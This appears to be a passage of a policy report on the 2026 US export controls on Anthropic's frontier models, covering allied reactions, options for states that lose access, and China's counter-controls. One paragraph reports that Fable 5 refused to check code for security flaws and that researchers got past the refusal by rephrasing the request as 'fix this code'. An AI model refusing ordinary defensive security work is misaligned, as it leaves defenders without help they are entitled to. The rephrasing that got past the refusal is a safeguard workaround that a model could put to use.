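For cyber risk, the evidence favours short restrictions on the few models that can do something no open-weight model can. These restrictions should expire after a few months and be reviewed sooner if a strong rival appears. CAISI could run private tests on each new Chinese model and publish the results within weeks, as it did with Kimi K3. Once an open-weight model passes the tests that justified a restriction, the government would have to show what the restriction still prevents.

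## Handling allies and other states that lose access

The US government did not consult its allies before its June 2026 order cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 was restored within three weeks, but allied governments now had to decide how much to spend on protection against another withdrawal. If they turn to other suppliers, the United States loses sales and influence.

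### The reaction abroad

Some organisations lost access to Mythos almost as soon as they got it. South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing, according to Shin's *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (2026). Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026) reported that Canada's government had gained access earlier that month. Two days after the US order, South Korea's science ministry was still establishing the facts and discussing how to respond, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

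According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced model while British hospitals were piloting it. But the model, Fable 5, had been public for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Most of the anger was about what Washington might withdraw in the future.

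Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate, and a spokesperson called for more technological independence, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

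In France, the order became an issue for the 2027 presidential election. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, the leading French AI company. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", according to Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. The minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence.

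President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit in Evian the following week. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models went on and off. He said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also asked what happens to an economy when a foreign government can switch off the AI it depends on, according to Silicon Canals.

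### An off switch, or the wrong legal tool?

Many Europeans concluded that the United States had a "kill switch" over its allies and had now used it. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order showed Washington can use AI access as a tool of foreign policy, unilaterally and immediately. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this power to China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz (*Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

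Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks it is wrong to read the withdrawal as an attack on Europe. If the press reports are right, officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and he finds that export law was the only power they could have used at once. Sanctions law requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct what companies make, and gives it no obvious power to recall a product. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine. Although export law applies to foreigners, Americans lost the models too, which would be a strange result for an attack on Europe.

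His account fits the events of 12 June better than the letter of 26 June. In that letter, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies but to no allied government, although White House officials had already heard Britain's plea. American defenders then had a model that British and Korean defenders did not. Officials may simply have found American organisations easier to vet. Still, an ally deciding how to protect itself can't rely on one administration's motives, because a later administration could exclude allies deliberately.

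The United States seems unlikely to cut off allies' access in order to coerce them. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, points out that it can pressure allies without shutting down its own most profitable companies. A dependent state should probably plan first for an outage of a few weeks on safety grounds, and for getting the strongest models months after American users, because preparing for these costs much less than preparing for a total embargo.

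### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power weaponised interdependence in 2019. Networks that carry payments or data around the world tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were the messages banks use to make international payments and the infrastructure of the internet.

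Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI. In their account, the hub is a few products and the cloud services that deliver them, and the June order closed the chokepoint. The theory also predicts that coercion drives users to look for ways to leave the hub, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

The comparison with payments is imperfect, because a bank needs the payment network that other banks use and cannot leave it on its own. The bank in Lyon can change its AI model without asking anyone, though it may have to rewrite some software. America's hold over AI users therefore depends mainly on having better models, and it weakens whenever a rival catches up.

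The panopticon effect arises because American providers receive their customers' questions and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data. Chatham House describes this as one reason other countries want their own data centres and models.

Europe had a similar shock in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. Cameron Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, recalls it in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European leaders called for a European internet, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

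Yet the EU still relies on other countries for about 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to official figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Angry speeches in June 2026 are therefore weak evidence that Europeans will stop buying American AI.

In the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon when companies wanted to sell it abroad, but let Americans use it freely at home. The controls failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers abroad wrote their own versions, and American companies lobbied for looser rules. By 2000 the US government had removed most of the controls.

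An encryption method can fit on a few pages and run on any computer. Open-weight models spread almost as easily, although running a large one takes expensive chips. Foreigners can't copy a closed model, because they have never had the file. The encryption precedent therefore suggests that controls on published models will fail, but it is much weaker evidence about controls on closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even a control that is bound to fail takes time to do so, and a state can suffer real harm in the meantime.

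The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of a cut-off was enough to make Europe, a close ally, build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Russia restored its GLONASS network and China launched BeiDou. The three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, offered its first services only in 2016, but a navigation system remains useful for decades once the satellites are up. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a state that wants its own has to keep paying for new ones. Europe is therefore less likely to build a full duplicate in AI than it was in navigation, and more likely to choose cheaper protection, such as keeping a second model ready.

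### What a dependent state can buy

The costs below come mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as rough orders of magnitude.

| Choice | Cost | What it protects against | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantee | Little money, but concessions on policy | Withdrawal without warning | The other government may break its promise |
| Open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign service | Imported chips; weaker models |
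| Pooled regional computing | Billions, shared between states | Being too small to afford a large data centre | Imported chips; slow decisions |
| Service that switches between models | A subscription or a fee for use | Loss of one supplier | An order that covers several suppliers |
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model now; $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027 | Dependence on foreign models | Imported chips; costs that rise every year |

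A guarantee of access costs little money, but the state offering it will want something in return. To secure a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its technology cooperation with China. It has also reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. A country with less money or more trade with China would find it hard to do the same.

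Domestic servers are the best value for most states. A government can download an open-weight model and run it in its own country for ministries, hospitals and power companies. It can also license a closed model and install it there, if the maker and the American government agree. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. At last year's price of roughly $38,000 for an H200, the chips would cost about $2.4 million, before servers, electricity and staff. Serving a whole government would take many such groups of chips, bringing the cost to tens of millions of dollars.

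Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs only a few million dollars more. The think tank CNAS (2026), which tracks such efforts in its Sovereign AI Index ("sovereign" here means under a state's own control), found that most national models of known origin are adapted from foreign ones, and that three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common. Depending on a downloaded model is much safer than depending on an online account, because if Meta stopped releasing models, the copies in government data centres would still work, although they would gradually become outdated.

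The government must store the weights itself, because the United States or China could restrict later releases or close a download site. It still needs chips to run them. Since November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, so the United States can also slow the use of stored weights there.

Pooling lets several states share a data centre that none could afford alone. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five of them would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site belonging to the American company SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America. Nolan reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU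 to share computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

### Switching between models

The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra as a commercial response to the June order. A customer sends it a task, and Fugu Ultra divides the work among models from several companies, checks the results and returns one answer. If one supplier's models become unavailable, it sends the work to the others. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* claims results comparable to those of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview "without the risk of export controls".

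The first part of that claim has some support. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 per cent, while the best of the models it draws on, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2. Most other gains were smaller, and GPT-5.5 alone beat Fugu Ultra on both long-document tests, according to figures in The Decoder. The scores for competing models come from their makers, who may have tested them differently.

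The second part is wrong, at least for the version Sakana launched. Fugu Ultra's best components, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are all American. It would have kept working under the June order, which named only Anthropic's two newest models, but an order covering all three companies would remove those components. Sakana planned to add more open-weight models and models of its own, which would reduce that risk. By September Sakana was also selling a version called Fugu Cyber, according to its *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*.

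The bank in Lyon could arrange something similar itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model kept on local servers. The bank should also practise switching between models, because software written for one often behaves differently with another. The American government follows much of this advice. A week before the order against Anthropic, the president issued a memorandum telling US national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of their own systems.

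### Training a frontier model

Almost no dependent state can train a competitive model from scratch. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Since 2016, the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $1 billion one year, a frontier run three years later would cost about $14 billion.

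A state that accepts being behind can spend far less. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so a developer can match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth a race, and would rather Europe built smaller, more efficient models. That approach is sensible for translating documents or summarising contracts, but riskier for finding software flaws, where a modest difference in ability can decide whether an attack works.

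National budgets reflect the same limits. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and totals outside the top few rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. That amount can pay for domestic servers and perhaps a national model adapted from an existing one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that many national plans also lack clear funding and technical expertise.

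### What governments have done since June

Most of the large European and Canadian plans came before the shutdown. The European Commission published its technology package on 3 June. The package aims for €422 billion in investment over ten years but has no settled way to pay for it. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would be subject to its strong sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called it "very feeble". Canada launched a $2.3 billion strategy the next day, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

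National AI projects were also multiplying well before then. A survey in Lawfare counted about 40 government-backed projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026. CNAS now tracks more than 170. Since April the share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent, which may be an early sign that governments want to rely less on American companies. But some of those projects began before the order, and a project without a foreign partner may still run on Nvidia chips.

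The clearest change since June has been in diplomacy. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that, at the G7 summit, Macron promoted a scheme to let "trusted partners" abroad use the most advanced models. Two weeks after the order, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other parts of the AI industry. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal one. By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership that could strengthen their bargaining position.

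Allies have regained much of the access they lost in June, but they have no promise that they will keep it. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, and security teams have been able to apply for places since October.

### Denied the model, but still under attack

When a state is cut off from the best models, its defenders must use weaker ones, while attackers can still get near-frontier abilities by downloading open-weight models or using closed ones through false accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this combination the main reason to treat access to AI as a question of national security.

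Suppose the United States denied the bank in Lyon every closed American model for six months. The bank and a criminal gang could both download GLM-5.3, so they would have equally good models, but the bank would have lost its head start. A bank in New York could spend months searching its payment software for flaws with Mythos before criminals had anything comparable, while the Lyon bank would start searching on the same day as the gang. A foreign intelligence service with covert access to a stronger closed model would be ahead of the Lyon bank from the start.

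The loss is greatest for software that only its owner can examine, and it also depends on the defender's skill. A large bank could benefit a lot from an open-weight model, but a small hospital running old systems may have nobody who can use one.

Restricting a model can also stop people from using it for ordinary defensive work. According to Rostoum, Fable 5 refused to check some code for security problems, so the researchers behind the June alarm asked it to "fix this code" instead. Defenders make that request every day. Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, read the research and concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, her point about everyday use is hard to dispute.

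For now, double exposure is a smaller danger than poor basic security. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems, default passwords and similar weaknesses. Costa Rica declared a national emergency over ransomware in 2022, before criminals had any of these models. A small state with a limited budget should fix these weaknesses before it pays for AI. The relative danger of double exposure will grow, however, as models get better at finding new flaws.

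### Keeping allies' trust

A government can promise to treat allied defenders as it treats its own, even though it cannot sensibly promise never to withdraw a dangerous model. Under such a rule, Lutnick's list of 26 June would have included the Korean agencies in Project Glasswing and any British bank that met the same security standard as an American one. American officials would have to vet organisations they know less well, and they might hesitate, given their reported worry about a Korean telecommunications company. Allied cybersecurity agencies could do part of the vetting and take responsibility for the organisations they recommend.

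Washington could also warn those agencies when it starts checking a suspected fault, and leave older models running during the check. It would lose little by doing either. Woodward and Rogoyski want standing agreements like those that protect energy supplies, with published criteria, consultation and remedies.

Allies can bargain with Washington, which gives assurances when it wants their cooperation. France blocked the EU from joining Pax Silica until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for chip factories. An informal assurance about access to models would be weaker than a law or a signed agreement, since the next commerce secretary could ignore it.

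Trust may return slowly whatever Washington does. After the Snowden leaks, the Obama administration declassified documents, appointed an independent review board and added protections for foreigners. Kerry gives the administration credit for these steps but says the distrust lasted.

### Selling AI abroad while withholding it

The June order also undercut the administration's own American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 to sell foreign buyers the whole American "stack" of chips, data centres, models and software. The Commerce Department opened applications in April, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Groups of American companies compete to offer ready-made packages, and the winners get faster decisions on export licences, priority for federal credit and help from American officials abroad.

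Two months later, the same department sent Anthropic the letter. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* also quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who thought that the order might be a one-off and that the programme's benefits were intact. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation against national security.

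Buying American chips, models and cloud services as a package deepens a country's dependence. The buyer decides how to set up the system and what rules govern its use, but the underlying technology remains largely under American control, as CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains. Switching to another supplier means replacing much more than a chatbot subscription, which a country can cancel.

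The administration relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200 partly because it feared that Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei. Reiners thinks allies that lose access to American models may likewise turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and which a state can run itself.

The programme could include the guarantee that Viola failed to get. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest writing enforceable promises of continued service into export packages. One such promise could let a buyer keep running the installed version of a model on local servers even if Washington blocked newer versions. The United States could not then recall the installed version. It might reasonably refuse those terms for a model like Mythos, but it would give up very little by accepting them for a model that open-weight rivals already match.

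## Preparing for countermeasures: China's own controls and the dispute over open-weight models

A country that keeps a Chinese open-weight model in case Washington cuts off access to American AI still depends on Beijing to let Chinese companies publish the next one. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on its own AI technology. It also has a record of responding to foreign trade restrictions within weeks, often with measures unrelated to AI. American officials have considered keeping Chinese models out of the United States.

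### How China retaliates

A state can respond to another country's restrictions by withholding something that country needs, punishing its companies or refusing to buy from it. China has done all three, if its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 count as a refusal to buy.

China's best-known means of retaliation is restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, drones and missiles. It processes most of the world's supply. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that applied beyond its borders, as Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* recounts. A Korean company that put Chinese rare earths in its motors could have needed China's permission to sell the motors abroad, much as a dealer in Dubai needs US permission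 to resell an American server. Both governments suspended these measures in November 2025.

In the next exchange, on 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies it believes support China's armed forces. On 22 June China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, to ten American companies. The finance ministry also barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American defence and other firms, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-security body. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones among the ten. Two others were rare-earth firms, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The export ban cut those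 two off from Chinese dual-use goods but did not stop rare-earth exports to the United States in general.

In August, China responded to American bans on foreign-made equipment and on imports from 43 Chinese companies with a wider set of measures. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, sanctioned seven American companies and opened its first national-security investigation into foreign trade, which may cover many printers and copiers. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) describes these measures. China responded similarly to the EU in July, blacklisting 14 EU organisations after the EU blacklisted 14 from China, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

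None of these measures was a response to the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order named no Chinese company, and Anthropic had no lawful customers in China to lose. Blacklisting a Chinese AI developer would be much more provocative. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American interagency panel had approved such listings before the administration held off on them. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures".

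Chinese officials have since drafted responses that include sanctions on American AI companies, The Next Web reports. Sanctions would hardly hurt Anthropic. Cutting off raw materials for chips would do far more damage, and China controls many of them, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). Before blacklisting a Chinese developer, a government should therefore find out which of its chip and defence suppliers depend on Chinese materials and build up stocks of those materials, because ten to fourteen days is too short to find another source.

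### China's controls on its own AI

China already had the legal means to keep AI technology in the country. Its commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The government can also block foreign takeovers. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

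On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI over the previous month, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the report. The meetings covered both closed and open models, and one source said officials talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national-security offences. Two of the three sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

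The Financial Times reported more specifically that officials had asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data, while still letting foreigners use the models as a service (summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*).

On 16 October the two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue that adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) serving national defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of other listed technology would need a licence.

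The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write and alter malicious code. It said that changes to the catalogue are routine and that this one was not aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft appeared.

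The draft covers almost the reverse of what the American order covered in June. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it exempts access through an API, website or app, but applies when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad. The bank in Lyon could still send questions to a server in China, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a private version of its model in the bank's data centre. This fits export law more naturally than the American order does, because the model itself crosses the border.

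The draft is least clear about open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, so it doesn't restrict models that are already available to download. But the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if every future release were exempt. Beijing may therefore be keeping the power to review the next powerful model before its developer publishes it. The draft is still milder than the limits on downloads that officials reportedly discussed in July.

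### Why Beijing might keep publishing, or stop

Open release partly compensates for China's shortage of chips. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Beijing can't match American hardware, so it lets developers around the world improve Chinese models. Wide use then leads to further improvement and wider use. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on the download site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission.

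Influence and prestige matter too, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised openness. The companies' motive is more commercial. BOFIT says they hope free models will win customers for their cloud and support services.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July piece by four of the newsletter's writers, imagines what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos and gives odds for three outcomes. It says the case for stopping open-weight releases comes mostly from China's security agencies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including groups that Beijing regards as enemies, and they could use one that finds software flaws to attack China's state-owned companies, whose defences are notoriously poor. A hacking tool is also more useful to China's spies if other countries don't have it.

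| Scenario | What happens | Odds given | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer publishes the weights with little interference, and Beijing tightens licensing afterwards | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Staged release | Ministries and state companies get the model first, then trusted firms; the public eventually gets a weakened version | 25–65% | 45% |
| Secret model | The state keeps the full version, and the public gets a weakened one | 10–45% | 22.5% |

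The reasons behind the four colleagues' guesses are useful, even though the guesses are not a reliable forecast. One writer observes that the benefits of openness to China are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a powerful security state. In the staged scenario, an official who approves a release can be blamed for the attacks that follow, so the official's safest course is to keep evaluating. The writer who considered a secret model the most likely outcome cited China's nuclear and satellite programmes, which it kept hidden for years. Nobody outside China knows exactly how much computing power it has, so it could hide a model more easily than a mine or factory.

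Events since July look most like open release. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft controls appeared. But GLM-5.3 still trails on long attacks, so Beijing may not yet have faced the decision ChinaTalk describes.

The most likely policy is probably a mixture of open release and restrictions. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models. Under this system, a hospital abroad would keep getting good models for ordinary work, but its security staff might not get the model they most needed.

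### Washington argues over Chinese models

The announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived a debate about restricting Chinese models in the United States. Officials were weighing blacklisting, limits on government purchasing and public security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios.

On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on behalf of nearly 200 American start-ups and other organisations. The signatories, who included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They argued that America should develop its own open models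 while letting developers use those already in circulation, and that a ban would not stop the technology spreading in other markets.

Suhail Doshi, who founded an AI infrastructure company, said a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), which quotes him, also cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that Chinese models handled nearly 60 per cent of American companies' usage there. That share probably overstates the models' importance in the wider economy, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and many large firms buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the British cost estimates for GLM-5.2 suggest that using Chinese models does save money.

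The same evening Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable on an industrial scale to build Kimi K3. Researchers objected that Fable had returned to the market only on 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. The short gap is strong evidence against the idea that Fable explains most of Kimi K3's ability, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

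On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a joint statement against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argued that open models let customers avoid depending on one provider, keep control of their data and defend themselves with tools comparable to the attackers'. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted the law to deal with unlawful distillation separately. Chow reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) that they were also concerned restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according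 to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Anthropic replied separately on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but he stressed that it is difficult to apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory safety tests for every model, open or closed, before release, and measures to slow China's AI development.

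OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both opposed a ban, but they disagreed about what to do instead. A testing requirement could become a ban in practice, because the US government can't make Moonshot submit a model but could forbid American websites and cloud companies to carry one that hadn't passed. The effect would depend on who does the testing. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release, so a government laboratory could sometimes test a model instead of relying on the developer to certify it.

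By mid-October the administration had imposed no general ban. Zhou reports that David Sacks suggested stronger defences against distillation could reduce the need for the government to step in. Congress was working on narrower rules. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

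Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", which take much of their weights or training material from a banned model. Neither proposal had become law by then.

American companies have also been building substitutes. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Amazon's Ergo is another option. These alternatives make the start-ups' prediction of mass closures look less convincing than it did in July, although switching would still require them to spend money and give up some performance.

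### What a ban on published weights can do

A ban can make a Chinese model inconvenient to use in the United States, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce for this reason. Narrower measures vary widely in their effects.

| Measure | What it can do | What it misses |
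|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing rules | Keep Chinese models, and software built on them, out of federal systems | Private users and models whose origin a seller hides |
| Orders to download sites | Make new copies harder to find | Existing copies, foreign sites and file-sharing |
| Orders to cloud companies | Cut off customers that can't run a large model themselves | Companies with their own chips, and foreign clouds |
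| Blacklisting the developer | Stop suppliers sending it American chips and software | Use of weights it has already published |

The Entity List, in the last row, mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. Press reports sometimes wrongly describe it as a way to block American access to a Chinese laboratory's technology, but someone who downloads a public file isn't supplying the laboratory with anything. A listing might still frighten American cloud companies into dropping the model.

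A broad ban is best applied through cloud companies, because few small firms own enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3 and most rent access instead. The ban would therefore fall mainly on legitimate American businesses. A ransomware gang in another country could keep using its copy, while American defenders would lose a cheap tool for finding the flaws it exploits.

Purchasing rules make more sense because they address a danger the government can control. If officials fear that a Chinese model will write unsafe code or mishandle secrets, they can keep it out of their own systems. Models derived from Chinese ones are harder to police. A lightly retrained model usually has weights close to the original's, so an inspector with both files can spot the connection. A model distilled from another may have entirely different weights, so proving its origin depends on training records or on answers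 that reveal the source.

### From an American control to a bank in Lyon

The American chip controls of 2022 helped create the open-weight models that now worry US officials. Chinese laboratories were short of chips and racing to respond to ChatGPT. Many began by building on models that Meta had published, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and open weights soon became central to their work. European firms later adopted the Chinese models because they were cheap and good.

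Suppose the bank in Lyon used Fable 5 to check its payment software and a Chinese model for routine work. On 12 June 2026 the American order cut off its access to Fable 5. The bank could switch the checking to GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own servers, but the results would be weaker and it would then rely on Chinese models for both jobs.

Beijing was meanwhile discussing its own restrictions. Fear of Mythos was one reason, according to Reuters' sources, but the June order may have contributed little, since China had begun tightening its hold on AI companies months earlier. If the October draft becomes final, the bank can keep its copy of GLM-5.2 and use newer Chinese models online. But if it pays Z.AI to install an unpublished model with better cyber skills, Z.AI may need a licence. The online service is a poor substitute for this work because the bank would send a description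 of its weaknesses to a company that Chinese law requires to help the intelligence services.

The bank would lose more if Beijing stopped the publication of strong models altogether, because the bank's stored copy would fall further behind the attackers' tools each month. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that this could happen after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

American purchasing rules could add to the pressure. If the FIREWALL Act passed, a French company that built the bank's security software on Kimi could not sell the same product to an American agency. The company would have to maintain a second version or stop using Kimi in the product altogether, and the bank could lose software that neither government had forbidden it to use.

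Besides storing Chinese models as they appear, the bank should keep an open-weight model from another country ready. Ergo would be a reasonable choice, even though it is about six months behind the best closed models.

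## Seeking agreement with other states on limits and access

A government that acts alone in withholding a model gains time only until a rival releases something comparable. If the rival agreed to withhold its models too, the restriction could last longer. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit the release of any model or decided who abroad may use one.

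### Talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted to manage particular security risks.

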